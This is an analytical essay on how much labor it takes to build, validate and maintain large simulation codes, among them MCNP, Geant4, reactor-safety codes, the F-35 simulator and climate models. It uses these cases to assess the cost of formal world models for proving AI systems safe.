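MCNP, a Los Alamos code that simulates how neutrons, photons and other particles travel through matter, covers a much narrower subject than a climate model. It uses the Monte Carlo method, which follows many imaginary particles one at a time and decides what happens to each with random numbers. Hendricks (1994), in *A Monte Carlo Code for Particle Transport*, explains the method with neutrons passing through a radiation shield. The program draws a random number ξ between 0 and 1 and calculates how far a neutron travels before it interacts with a nucleus:

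x = −ln(1 − ξ) / (ρσ)

Here ρ is the density of nuclei in the shield, and σ, the cross section, measures how likely a nucleus is to interact with the neutron. A second random number decides whether the nucleus absorbs or scatters the neutron, and a third sets the new direction. The program repeats these steps until the neutron escapes or a nucleus absorbs it. If 47 of 100 neutrons escape, the estimated probability of escape is 47%, with a relative statistical error of just under 11%.

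The basic procedure needs little code, partly because MCNP reads measured cross sections from separate data libraries. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory counted only 12,697 lines in an early version from around 1980. Yet according to the abstract of *MCNP* (1985), one Los Alamos group spent approximately 250 person-years developing the code. COCOMO II would predict about four person-years for a program as long as the early version. Even if MCNP had tripled in length by 1985, the prediction would be only about 13.

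Some of the gap may reflect work on the separate codes that came before MCNP. Much of the rest probably reflects work on methods, such as following more of the neutrons that matter to the answer and fewer of the others, then weighting the results so that the average stays correct. According to Hendricks, modern techniques of this kind make calculations many orders of magnitude faster at the same statistical accuracy. Such a technique may take years to invent and test but add only a few hundred lines, so copying the code would have taken far less than 250 person-years.

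A later abstract, *MCNP Monte Carlo*, claims "over a megahour" of development and refinement over 50 years. If that means a million person-hours, it is about 550 person-years at COCOMO II's rate of 152 hours a month. The 50 years go back to the invention of the Monte Carlo method in the 1940s, so the figure covers the development of the field as well as the writing of the program.

Los Alamos later merged two separate versions of MCNP, MCNP5 and MCNPX. The merger took around six years and "many dozen human-years" (Rising, 2025, *The MCNP®6 code*). The first production release of the merged code, MCNP6, came out in 2013. In much of the neutron physics it ran 20 to 30% slower than MCNP5, and the developers had to optimize it by hand to recover the speed. This was a favorable case for combining existing models, because MCNP5 and MCNPX were both working codes for the same kind of problem. Climate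 groups can avoid some of the difficulty because a coupler lets each component remain a separate program.

By 2024, MCNP6 had about 500,000 lines of code, including the build system and utilities. In *MCNP6 Developments*, Rising (2024) reports eight to ten core developers and roughly 20 people involved in all. The length of the code is therefore a poor guide to how many people work on it at any one time.

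Geant4, a toolkit that began at the European physics laboratory CERN, also simulates particles passing through matter. Its research and development phase ran from 1994 to the end of 1998, and the first test version appeared in April 1997 (Verderi, 2023, *Community software*). About 100 scientists from more than ten experiments took part (Geant4 Collaboration, *About Geant4*). Several groups had already spent more than five years on pilot projects, which the Geant4 Collaboration says strongly influenced the design and gave it confidence in its choice of programming language. Counting from the first pilots, development took about a decade.

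Most of Geant4's contributors today work on it part-time, so a headcount of 100 can't be converted directly into person-years. In January 2023, the 143 members reported work equal to 36.5 full-time posts, or about a quarter of a post each, in a census that Verderi describes as "quite inaccurate". If the original 100 scientists also gave a quarter of their time, their four years of work would total about 100 person-years. They may well have given more during the main development phase.

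The census also shows roughly how the labor is divided. Almost 25 years after the first release, two physics groups still accounted for about 17 of the 36.5 posts, nearly half the reported effort. One worked on electromagnetic physics and the other on hadronic physics, which concerns protons, neutrons and related particles. Geometry had between two and three posts, while software management and documentation had less than one each. Each full round of physics validation takes about a month because people have to examine the results.

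### Codes for engineering design

The US defense department's CREATE program writes simulation codes for designing ships, aircraft and antennas. It grew out of a senior official's 2007 call for ways to improve how the department buys equipment, according to the DoD High Performance Computing Modernization Program's *Impact Statements*. *Highlights of the CREATE Program* reports that the program released five products in 2010, including Kestrel 1.0, for fixed-wing aircraft, and version 0.1 of a ship-shock code.

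CREATE went from the call to a first release in three years, much faster than ASCI. The comparison may overstate CREATE's speed, since a version 1.0 can still be far from complete and the developers may have started from existing code. Still, CREATE divided its work into separate products, which ASCI's integrated codes did not allow. A ship designer can use the ship code whether or not the antenna code works, so one late product need not delay the others.

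Post established CREATE and was still leading it when he described it in *CREATE* (2017), so his experience with ASCI probably influenced its methods. CREATE releases a new version of each product every year, so users can test a code long before it is complete. By late 2015, more than 110 defense organizations were using the tools to assess more than 70 weapon systems, according to slides from CREATE (2015). This is good evidence that the codes were useful, but it doesn't show how much they cost.

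LS-DYNA, which car makers use to simulate crashes, is a commercial example. It descends from DYNA3D, a code that John Hallquist began at Livermore in the 1970s and at first developed alone. Ansys, an engineering software company, bought Hallquist's firm in 2019 and spent about $495 million on research and development in 2023, according to its annual report. That figure covers the whole company, which also sold software for fluids, electronics and optics, so developing one structural code must cost much less per year.

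Useful programs can be far smaller than any of these. NASA collected figures on flight dynamics software, which includes programs that calculate which way a spacecraft is pointing and how to adjust its orbit. The average project had a team of about five, lasted 16 months and took eight staff-years. It delivered 62,000 lines of code, including 57,000 that the team had developed. Even the largest project took only 11 staff-years. Not all of these programs are strictly simulation models, but they calculate the behavior of real systems from explicit equations.

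COCOMO II predicts about 21 person-years for 57,000 lines, so the NASA teams needed less than half the expected effort. Their technical staff had an average of four years' experience with the same kind of application, and their managers had six. The low effort therefore reflects practice at writing similar programs as well as the size of the task. Developers of the first formal world model would not have that advantage, although they might gain it after building several.

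### Models of a living cell

A world model for medical diagnosis would have to represent the human body, while biologists have so far built models of single bacteria. In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (2012), Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues simulated the life cycle of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. They divided the cell's processes into 28 submodels, including metabolism and the copying of DNA, and used whatever mathematics suited each process. The submodels ran separately for one simulated second at a time, and the program combined their results after each second.

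This arrangement lets people work on the submodels separately, but it assumes that the processes are nearly independent over one second. A proof would have to bound the error from this assumption, as it would for the cloud terms in a climate model.

To model one of the simplest known organisms, Karr and colleagues drew on more than 900 publications and used more than 1,900 measured parameters. Even if a program had written all the equations, they would still have had to find and reconcile values from those papers.

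Later models cover more of biology but have similar difficulties. Macklin and colleagues (2020) built a model of *E. coli* that represented 43% of its well-annotated genes. When they combined measurements from many laboratories, they found that some were inconsistent with each other. For example, the reported activity of the molecules that make RNA and protein was too low for the cell to divide as fast as it does. Thornburg and colleagues (2022) modeled a synthetic bacterium with 493 genes, close to the fewest that can sustain a living cell. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes and many types of cell, so a model of the body would cost much more, but these projects are weak evidence of how much more.

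### Comparing the cases

The figures below count different kinds of work, and an empty cell means that there is no figure reliable enough to include.

| Case | Size | Team | Person-years | Years to first useful version | What the figures count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI weapons code | 184,000–500,000 lines | 15–30 | 120–240 | About 8 | Typical staff multiplied by typical schedule | Post and Votta; Post for lines |
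| MCNP to 1985 | 12,697 lines in an early version | | About 250 | | Development by one group, including methods | *MCNP*; Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory for lines |
| MCNP to the 1990s | | | About 550 | | A claimed million hours over 50 years, converted | *MCNP Monte Carlo* |
| MCNP6 merger | About 500,000 lines in 2024 | | "Many dozen" | About 6 | Combining two finished codes | Rising; Rising for lines |
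| Geant4 | | About 100 scientists | | 4, after more than 5 years of pilots | Time from project start to first release | Verderi; Geant4 Collaboration; Geant4 Collaboration |
| CREATE | | | | About 3 | Time from the 2007 call to first releases | DoD High Performance Computing Modernization Program; *Highlights of the CREATE Program* |
| NASA flight-dynamics program | 62,000 lines | 5 | 8 | 1.3 | Average over the projects studied | NASA |
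| *Mycoplasma genitalium* model | 28 submodels, over 1,900 parameters | | | | Contents of the published model | Karr and colleagues |

The cases come from organizations that happened to publish figures, mostly large government laboratories, so they are not a representative sample. Even so, effort ranges widely, from eight person-years to several hundred, and code length explains only part of the difference. The early MCNP was about a fifth as long as an average NASA program, but by 1985 its developers had put in about 30 times as much labor.

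One cause is the number of processes a code has to couple. Post (2005), in *Mitigating the risks facing large-scale computational science*, says that one to three scientists can write a code with a few effects. He estimates that a code coupling many effects at different scales takes 10 to 30 professionals five to ten years, or 50 to 300 person-years. The weapons codes fit within that range, as does the lower estimate for CliMA. According to Post and Votta, a sophisticated climate model may include 50 or more effects, which helps to explain why the established climate models exceed the range.

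Coupling takes so much work because the effects influence one another. A team can test an ocean model against ocean data and an atmosphere model against weather data, then find that the two drift into an unrealistic climate when joined. Finch failed at this stage, even though its team started with three existing codes. Counting the existing parts therefore underestimates the remaining work.

The maturity of the theory also matters. NASA's programmers could rely on equations of motion that physicists had settled long before, but Geant4's developers had no single theory of hadronic physics that worked at every energy. *The Geant4 software toolkit evolution over the past decade* (Verderi, 2025) describes separate families of models for four overlapping energy ranges, several of which have rival models with different strengths and weaknesses. Where two models overlap, the program chooses between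 them at random, with odds that depend on the energy. This is a sensible way to get realistic averages, but a proof would need a bound that held for every model the program might choose.

The third influence is the range of uses. Hendricks lists applications of MCNP in oil exploration, nuclear power, arms control, medicine and space flight, and says new applications may require new features. Geant4 now covers energies from a few electronvolts, for studying DNA damage, up to those of CERN's largest particle collider. The developers of both codes served thousands of people with different problems. Someone who needed only the dose behind one type of shield could leave out most of those features.

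Builders of a formal world model can control the range of uses more than the other two causes. They can limit the model to one kind of decision, but choosing a smaller project does not make the theory of clouds or cells more mature. Limiting the uses also reduces the work only partly. ASCI's codes had a single main purpose and a fixed set of requirements but still took about eight years, because even one nuclear explosion involves many strongly coupled processes.

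## What it takes to show that a simulation can be trusted

A simulation code that runs may still give wrong answers, so teams have to test it before anyone relies on it. Verification checks whether the code solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether those equations describe the real system well enough. Accreditation is an authority's formal decision that the model may be used for a stated purpose. A program that correctly solves its equation for a falling feather would pass verification, but it would fail validation if the equation left out air resistance. A model that gives the right average rainfall over a decade might pass both and still be useless for predicting whether a dam will overflow next spring.

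Verification is usually the cheapest of the three because it needs only mathematics and a computer. In one common method, programmers choose a smooth function, work out what extra term would make it an exact solution of the equations, and add that term to the code. They then compare the code's answer with the chosen function. If the numerical method is second-order accurate, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to about a quarter. An error that shrinks more slowly suggests a mistake.

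Validating a simulation requires measurements of the real system. But people often simulate events such as a reactor accident, an air war or a doubling of carbon dioxide because they cannot try them out. These measurements are therefore scarcest for the conditions in which the model matters most.

### Reactor-safety codes

Computer codes for nuclear power plant safety calculate what happens if a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so emergency systems have to get water back to it before its metal cladding overheats. The codes model the turbulent flow of steam and water through the plant, using many formulas that researchers fitted to experiments.

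Idaho National Laboratory developed one of these codes, RELAP5, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starting in the 1970s. French organizations led by the country's atomic energy commission began another, CATHARE, in 1979. The NRC later combined the capabilities of four older codes, including RELAP5, in TRACE. Counting only programmers' hours would miss much of the labor behind these codes, because they also depend on experiments in large, purpose-built installations.

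The most ambitious was the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho, a working 50-megawatt reactor that the US government built to stage accidents. The project began in the 1960s, but the first nuclear test was not until December 1978, and the last was in 1985. Even this reactor produced only about a sixtieth of the heat of a large commercial one. France built BETHSY, an electrically heated model of a power plant at full height and about a hundredth of the volume, and used its results to test CATHARE.

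Steam and water may not behave the same way in a full-size plant as in a small test facility. Germany, Japan and the United States studied this together, partly with a German facility that had a full-scale reactor vessel and used injected steam in place of a heated core. They found that emergency water reached the bottom of the vessel more easily than small-scale tests had suggested. The small-scale results had therefore erred on the safe side, but confirming this required full-scale tests.

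Specialists working through the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency organized the experiments into validation matrices, which list physical phenomena along one side and test facilities along the other. Each cell shows how well a facility covers a phenomenon. Some tests isolate one phenomenon, while others imitate a whole plant. Developers can use the matrices to see where they lack adequate data, including gaps that a general claim that a code has been "validated" would hide.

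The NRC's main rule on these accidents, 10 CFR 50.46, dates from 1974 and requires, among other limits, that the calculated temperature of the cladding stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). At first, plant owners had to use pessimistic assumptions, such as 20% more heat from the fuel than the standard of the time predicted. In 1988, after years of further experiments, the NRC also began to accept best-estimate calculations, which aim to be realistic, provided that the owner states the uncertainty and shows a high probability of staying within the limits (95% is enough under NRC guidance).

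*Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack and colleagues, 1989) showed how to calculate that uncertainty for a large pipe break. Experts first ranked the phenomena by their effect on the cladding temperature. The analysts then used experiments to set an error range for the important ones and calculated how much those errors could change the result.

A German safety organization later developed a simpler method from a theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Analysts draw a random value for every uncertain input, run the code, and repeat. The chance that all of n runs fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. Analysts can therefore be 95% confident that the highest temperature in 59 runs is an upper limit for 95% of cases. The required number of runs is the same however many inputs are uncertain.

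But this holds only if the analysts have chosen the right ranges for the inputs. If the code leaves out something that happens in a real accident, running it more times will not reveal the omission. Analysts have to rely on the experiments and the expert ranking to check the ranges and look for omissions, and these account for much of the work.

### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

In the F-35 fighter program, validation fell behind the rest of the project. The Pentagon needed to test the aircraft in combat conditions before approving full-rate production, but its open-air test ranges could not reproduce the most modern air defenses. It therefore needed a simulator that ran the F-35's own mission software alongside models of other weapons and of enemy systems.

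A fiscal 2009 report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), *F-35 JSF*, describes a roadmap for accrediting the program's laboratories and models under a 2007 strategy. The simulator was to be Lockheed Martin's Verification Simulation (VSim). In another report, also titled *F-35 JSF*, DOT&E warned that the program might fail to show that VSim represented the aircraft faithfully.

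To validate VSim, testers had to collect a great deal of data from real flights, including radar and sensor signals, the behavior of the onboard computers and the paths of weapons. A pilot would then fly the same scenario in the simulator, and the testers would compare the results. POGO's *Pentagon Tester Warns Against F-35 Block Buy*, a watchdog group's summary of DOT&E's report for 2015, quotes the test office as finding that accreditation work had "completely stalled" that year. DOT&E blamed poor leadership and management at both the program office and the contractor.

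In September 2015 the program office canceled VSim and decided to have the Navy's aviation command build a replacement, the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE). POGO puts spending on VSim at $250 million. It predicted that the JSE would miss the tests planned for 2018 and would probably never be verified well enough to use. The JSE did miss those tests, but it was eventually verified well enough to use.

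Robert Behler, then the director of operational testing, told lawmakers that the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), originally due in late 2017, would be ready in July 2020. In August 2020 the program office determined that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities and could not be used for further testing until it was fixed, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, a 2021 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Five years after choosing the JSE, the program was still waiting for three universities to report on whether the simulator was feasible, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Joint Program Office Expects to Receive Analysis on Feasibility of Joint Simulation Environment*.

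The program then validated the simulator's components before testing the whole system. Breaking Defense (2022) reported in March that component validation should finish in May and system tests should run through the fall. The component work consisted of 88 packages, about half of which were complete when the program's head described it in Defense News' *F-35 production decision won’t come until end of fiscal 2023*.

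Validation kept revealing new faults. In April 2022 the simulator had 32 deficiencies that the program had to fix before the final tests, and six remained in February 2023, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023). For example, the display lost track of certain surface-to-air missile threats under some conditions, which could make the aircraft look better or worse than it was.

The Air Force's test center, AFOTEC, says progress improved after late 2022, when the F-35 test team joined the accreditation work and took over managing the JSE program. AFOTEC was describing its own side's work, but the rapid progress that followed is consistent with its account. An executive committee accredited the simulator on September 1, 2023, and the team finished all 64 test missions by September 21.

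The accreditation came "with limitations". DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that 65 deficiencies remained, some in the model of the F-35 itself. The test office reviewed the team's planned workarounds and judged that the tests would still be adequate. The tests consisted of 11 missions defending against aircraft, 22 defending against cruise missiles, and 31 combining attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defenses. These were the final 42% of the required mission trials, according to DOT&E.

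The delay also held up the formal decision to begin full-rate production, although the simulator was not responsible for all of the slip.

| Plan or outcome | Date of the decision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | March 2012 | GAO |
| Later plan | December 2019 | Defense News |
| Plan in May 2020 | September 2020 to March 2021 | GAO |
| Plan in March 2021 | No date | GAO |
| Plan in May 2023 | September 2023 to March 2024 | GAO |
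| Outcome | March 2024 | GAO |

The May 2020 dates come from GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020) and the outcome from GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024). The aircraft had its own problems in the earlier years. Gilmore (2016), then the director of operational testing, told the Senate that the program had once planned to begin these tests in 2013. He called the new date of August 2017 unrealistic, citing unstable software, unmodified test aircraft and unfinished weapons testing.

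By May 2023 the F-35 program had delivered more than 900 aircraft, over a third of the planned total, and people were relying on them even though the tests meant to show that the F-35 was ready for full production were not complete. If a formal world model arrived years after the AI system it was meant to check, people could likewise already be relying on that system.

The 65 remaining deficiencies also show how accreditation differs from proof. An official can decide that a known fault will not matter in a particular test. A proof does not allow for that judgment, so the model's builders would have to correct each fault or widen the model's limits enough to cover it.

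### How climate modelers test and tune their models

Climate models have no equivalent of the F-35's executive committee. *Engineering the Software for Understanding Climate Change* (2009), by Steve Easterbrook and Timothy Johns, found that modelers at the Met Office had much in common with open-source and agile software teams, which build programs in small steps with frequent feedback, but had developed their own methods of verification and validation.

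Easterbrook (2017), in *Verifying the Forecast*, describes the process as experiment-driven development, in which testing is part of the research. A scientist identifies a weakness in the model, forms a hypothesis about how to correct it, changes the code and runs the new version as an experiment. Colleagues review the results, and the change enters the next version only if they accept it. Otherwise the scientist tries another hypothesis.

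Some tests are simple. If a change should not affect the results, modelers can run the old and new versions and check that the outputs match bit for bit. They can also see whether the model crashes or a variable drifts outside its normal range. Errors are harder to find when the output looks realistic. Easterbrook's examples are a wrongly configured model that leaves out the intended process and a model that gets the right results for the wrong reasons.

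Jon Pipitone and Easterbrook found that three climate models had few reported defects for the size of their code. The developers may simply be careful, since they are experts who use the models themselves. But Easterbrook also suggests that scientists may put up with poor code when it doesn't affect their research, and that a model may be reliable only in the narrow range of uses they have tried. A low count of reported defects is therefore weak evidence that a model would be safe to use for something new.

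Modelers also compare their models with one another by running the same experiments. The first Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1996, had one experiment and 19 models from 16 centers. The fifth round, in 2010–2011, had 110 experiments and 45 models from 24 centers, which produced 841 runs and 3.3 petabytes of data. Easterbrook regards these projects as a form of software benchmarking. Modelers can use them to find a model that behaves differently from the rest, but not an error that all the models share.

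Tuning is the adjustment of a model's uncertain terms, such as those for clouds. According to *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin and colleagues, 2017), the main target that modeling groups share is the balance between the energy Earth receives from the Sun and the energy that leaves it. Earth reflects about 100 watts of sunlight per square meter, mostly from clouds, and its current net energy gain is about 1 watt per square meter. A 1% error in reflected sunlight is therefore about as large as the net gain.

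If modelers tuned a model to a set of observations, matching those observations is not an independent test of the model. Two errors may also cancel out. For example, a model with too few clouds that are each too bright can reflect the right amount of sunlight today but the wrong amount in a warmer climate.

Easterbrook distinguishes evaluating a model from judging whether it is fit for a purpose. Judging fitness includes checking that scientists chose a suitable configuration for their question and used the results appropriately. This is close to accreditation, but climate scientists do it through peer review and published assessments, without formal certification.

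### What decades of work bought in precision

Estimates of climate sensitivity give a rough measure of what the testing and research have achieved. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Scientists have published ranges for it since 1979, when a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by Jule Charney estimated it from two groups' models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has reassessed it several times.

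| Assessment | Range | Description of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 °C | Near 3 °C, with a probable error of 1.5 °C |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 °C | At least 66% likely |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 °C | At least 66% likely |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4 °C | At least 66% likely |

The range stayed roughly 3 °C wide for over three decades and then halved. The comparison is loose because Charney's panel and the IPCC defined their ranges differently. New evidence can also widen the range, as it did in 2013 when estimates from observed warming pointed to lower values.

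The IPCC reached the narrower range by relying on evidence about individual processes such as cloud changes, on warming since the 19th century, and on past climates such as the last ice age. It no longer set its range directly from the spread of model results. The newest models available to it in 2021 gave sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, a wider spread than Charney's.

Sherwood and colleagues (2020) showed how to combine different kinds of evidence in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. Each kind leaves a wide range by itself. But the ice age record and the modern temperature record have different sources of error, so they are unlikely to both be wrong in the same direction by the same amount. The combined evidence gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C for climate sensitivity.

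This is only a partial measure of what climate models have achieved. Scientists also built them to study rainfall, sea ice and much else, and needed them to interpret the observations that narrowed the range. But the measure does suggest that writing more model code would not have produced the same precision without satellite records, ice cores and the work of reconciling them.

### How much of the time was not programming

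Dates show only roughly how the work was divided between programming and testing, because the two overlap. The JSE took eight years from the decision to build it to accreditation. After five years it was complete enough for the program office to find that it did not represent the aircraft properly. The remaining three years, more than a third of the total, went largely to correcting and validating it. Evaluating the Met Office's LFRic and preparing it for service will probably take longer than the JSE's three years.

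Validation probably took a larger share of the effort for reactor codes than for other simulation models, because some of the experiments required building facilities first. The Idaho test reactor alone took more than a decade to reach its first nuclear test. COCOMO II's allowance for testing does not cover such facilities or experiments.

A third of the calendar time therefore seems a reasonable minimum for experiments, data and review in a high-stakes model, although this estimate comes from very few cases. In a domain where nobody has made the necessary measurements, this work could easily take longer than the programming.

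### What evidence would establish a bound

Supporters of formal world models can reply that a safety proof needs only a sound over-approximation, not this much precision, so the builders can skip the tuning. Reactor regulation gives this reply some support. The NRC licensed plants on pessimistic assumptions from 1974, long before it accepted realistic calculations with stated uncertainties.

But someone has to show that the assumptions are pessimistic. In a complicated accident, an assumption that raises the temperature early may lower it later, so combining several cautious assumptions does not guarantee a cautious result. The NRC's assumptions also relied on experiments. They were expert judgments about what would be safe enough, and nobody had proved that they covered every possible accident.

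Physical law provides the firmest bounds. Conservation of energy limits how hot the fuel can get with a given amount of heat, however the steam behaves, and nobody has to repeat an experiment to confirm that limit. Such limits are often too loose to prove anything useful, but engineers can sometimes tighten them by controlling the system itself, for instance by fitting a machine with a governor that physically keeps it below a certain speed.

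Where neither approach is enough, the builders have to rely on tests, and strict bounds need a great many of them. Suppose that testers compare the model with reality n times and never see the real system leave the model's limits. To claim with 95% confidence that this happens less often than a rate ε, they need

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε), or about 3/ε for small ε

A 99% guarantee over a thousand steps requires an error rate of one in 100,000 per step. Showing that rate by testing alone would take about 300,000 successful comparisons, all independent and representative of the conditions in which people will use the model. This may be feasible for a cheap component on a test bench, but not for a reactor accident or a century of climate change.

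Rare conditions and unknown processes are even harder to account for. Widening the range of a known parameter does not help if the model leaves out a process. Checking whether the model's assumptions hold while the AI system runs would help where people can detect a violation early enough to stop the AI system safely. In a slow system such as the climate, the damage might already be irreversible by the time people detect the violation.

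The evidence for a lower limit on climate sensitivity is stronger than the evidence for an upper limit. In 2021 the IPCC judged it virtually certain (at least 99% likely) that the value was above 1.5 °C, but it could not rule out values above 5 °C. A proof that some level of emissions is safe would need the upper limit.

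## Keeping a large model working and current

A simulation model needs further work to stay reliable after it passes its tests. Computers wear out, scientists publish better measurements, users find errors, and the people who wrote the program retire. If people used a world model to check an AI system, someone would have to pay to maintain the model for as long as the system ran.

### What upkeep consists of

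Fixing errors is the most familiar part of maintaining a large model. Developers also have to adapt the program to new machines, because climate models stay in use for decades and outlast the supercomputers they run on. They also have to add new science, which accounted for most of the Met Office model's growth of 60,000 lines a year.

How hard it is to recalibrate a model to new data depends on where its builders keep the data. MCNP stores its measured cross sections in separate files, so users could switch to the 2018 and 2024 editions of the main American nuclear-data library largely without anyone rewriting the code. Climate modelers have a harder job because many of their adjustable terms affect one another. After replacing one cloud formula, they may have to retune several others to restore the energy balance.

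Replacing staff is costly because much of what they know about a model is not in its documentation. If people stay for an average of five years and need the first year to learn the code, about a fifth of the team is still learning it at any time.

When people keep changing a domain, maintenance can require continual rewriting, as it did for XCON, a program of hand-written rules for configuring computers.

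### How much of the work is upkeep

The best-known figures come from *Software Maintenance Management* (1980), in which Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson surveyed 487 data-processing organizations. Managers reported that about half of their staff's time went to maintaining existing programs. Of that maintenance time, about 42% went to enhancements for users, 21% to fixing errors, 18% to adapting programs to changes in data and files, and 6% to adapting them to changes in hardware. Eliminating errors would therefore have saved only about a tenth of total staff time.

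Those figures are managers' estimates for business software. Stephen Schach and colleagues, in *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories* (2003), classified recorded changes to three programs, including the core of the Linux operating system, and found that more than half were corrections. Both results could be right, since a correction may take much less time than an enhancement. But the share of upkeep that goes to fixing errors is uncertain.

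Comparable figures for research software are harder to find. In *How Do Scientists Develop and Use Scientific Software?* (2009), Jo Hannay and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists, who spent about 30% of their working time developing software. That figure does not separate work on new programs from upkeep.

Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system with Laszlo Belady, proposed several "laws" of software evolution. The first is that a program in real use becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep changing it. The second is that these changes make the program more complex unless people also work to simplify it. A team that only adds features will therefore find each new one harder to add.

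These laws are generalizations from a few programs, and later evidence is mixed. Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu (2000) found that Linux had grown faster and faster over six years, although increasing complexity should have slowed its growth.

Lehman exempted programs that only have to meet a fixed specification, such as a routine that calculates a mathematical function. Once such a program is correct, nobody has to change it. He put weather forecasting in a different class, because forecasters compare approximate results with the real weather and revise their methods accordingly. A formal world model would belong in the same class as weather forecasting. Its builders could prove that a program matches the model exactly, but they would still have to revise the model as they learned more about the world.

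### The arithmetic of a fixed team

If building a model took B person-years and each year of upkeep takes a fraction m of that effort, the model needs a permanent staff of mB people. At an assumed rate of 10%, a model that took 1,000 person-years to build needs 100 people, and a team of 50 can maintain a model that took at most 500 person-years to build.

| Yearly upkeep rate | Staff for a 1,000 person-year model | Largest model that 50 people can sustain |
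|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 2,500 person-years |
| 5% | 50 | 1,000 person-years |
| 10% | 100 | 500 person-years |
| 20% | 200 | 250 person-years |

COCOMO II provides a rough check on the 10%. It treats a year of maintenance as a small development project, sized by the number of lines programmers add or change. It then increases that size to account for understanding the old code, by about 12% if the programmers know it fairly well. With nominal ratings, adding 60,000 lines a year takes about 25 people, or 5% of the 490 person-years needed to build a million-line program. Changing another 60,000 existing lines raises the total to about 54 people, or 11%.

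Both estimates include new science, so a group that only kept an old model running would need fewer people. Roughly 20 people in all work on MCNP6, less than 4% of the 550 person-years implied by the longest estimate of the code's history. A rate of 10% is therefore plausible for a model that must keep up with an active science, but probably too high for a narrow code with settled physics.

Upkeep also slows construction, because the finished parts of a model need attention while people are still writing the rest. With a constant team of N people, the amount of working model after t years, measured by the effort needed to build it, is

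B(t) = (N/m) × (1 − e^(−mt))

With upkeep at 10% a year, a team of 50 puts in 500 person-years over ten years but ends up with a model containing about 316 person-years of work. After twenty years, it has put in 1,000 person-years and the model contains about 432. A team of 150 needs 11 years to complete a 1,000 person-year model, compared with less than seven without upkeep.

The total labor spent on a model overstates the labor needed to build it once, which weakens the labor objection in one respect. Modelers in Paris estimate that their climate model took 50 people 20 years. If each year's upkeep took 5 to 10% of the labor that had gone into building the existing model, about 370 to 570 of those 1,000 person-years went to keeping earlier work usable. A second team that started with the finished science could avoid much of that upkeep.

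It would still have to maintain its own model afterwards. If yearly maintenance took 10% of the labor of building a model, ten world models of 1,000 person-years each would need 1,000 permanent staff. Their salaries would total $150 million a year at the rate Easterbrook assumed for climate modelers.

### A move to new hardware

A new computer of a familiar type may require only modest changes, but a new type of processor can force developers to rewrite much of a model. The Swiss weather service, MeteoSwiss, used a forecasting model called COSMO, a Fortran program written for conventional processors. Starting around 2010, MeteoSwiss and its partners rewrote much of it to run on graphics processors, which can do many simple calculations at once.

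They rewrote the dynamical core in C++, using a library they had created for the purpose. For most of the remaining code, they kept the Fortran and added compiler instructions for running it on the new processors. They had to convert nearly all of the calculation because copying data between the two kinds of processor at every time step would have wiped out much of the speedup.

The new version entered daily service in 2016, about six years after the work began. MeteoSwiss used it for about eight years, then replaced COSMO in 2024 with ICON, which developers also had to adapt to graphics processors. *To Exascale and Beyond* (2024) reports that the E3SM project took five years to write a new atmosphere model for such machines.

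Developers then have to show that the program still simulates the same climate on the new machine. For CESM, NCAR devised a statistical test that compares runs on the new machine with the spread among 151 one-year runs on a trusted one. Yuan and colleagues used a similar test on their copy of the land model. NCAR's test is a sensible way to catch mistakes in a port, but it does not prove that the two programs are equivalent.

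### Missing code and low quality scores

Outsiders can inspect a model only if its builders keep the code and let others read it. In *Code accessibility and code quality across phases of the models*, García-Rodríguez, Rodeiro-Iglesias and Añel (2026) tried to obtain every model from the first six phases of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. They first tried official download links, then contacted institutions by email and telephone.

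They obtained code for 59 of 262 models, or 23%. The 262 included 121 coupled models, and they obtained code for 18 of these: one from the third phase, ten from the fifth and seven from the sixth. They found no code from the first two phases, because the modeling groups had not preserved it. One passage in the paper gives 59 as the number of accessible coupled models, but the other totals and the full list of models support 59 as the count for all 262 models.

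A model's code may still exist even when researchers cannot obtain it. García-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that some groups face legal restrictions or have inherited code that they are not allowed to share. They asked the groups that refused access to explain why, but none responded. They also had no right to redistribute the code of nine of the models they did obtain.

The researchers also scored the code with FortranAnalyser, a program they had written to examine source code without running it. Fortran accounted for more than three quarters of the code in 15 of the 18 coupled models. FortranAnalyser awards up to ten points for things like helpful comments, explicit declaration of variables and few nested loops. The scores ranged from 2.774 for a NASA model to 4.643 for the latest model from IPSL in Paris. The paper's text gives the top of the range as about 4.3, which does not match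 its table.

García-Rodríguez and colleagues see an improvement over time. The average score in their table rises from about 3.6 in the fifth phase to 3.9 in the sixth, but the two phases contain different models, so the increase is weak evidence of a general trend. IPSL's score rose from 3.974 to 4.643 after an assessment with FortranAnalyser, which suggests that deliberate work on quality can help. The scores for NASA's model and CESM barely changed.

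Newcomers take longer to understand code with poor comments and a complicated structure, so a low score is more relevant to the cost of replacing staff and of expert audits than to whether a model gives correct answers. FortranAnalyser does not check the equations, and García-Rodríguez and colleagues know of no evidence that the scientific results are invalid.

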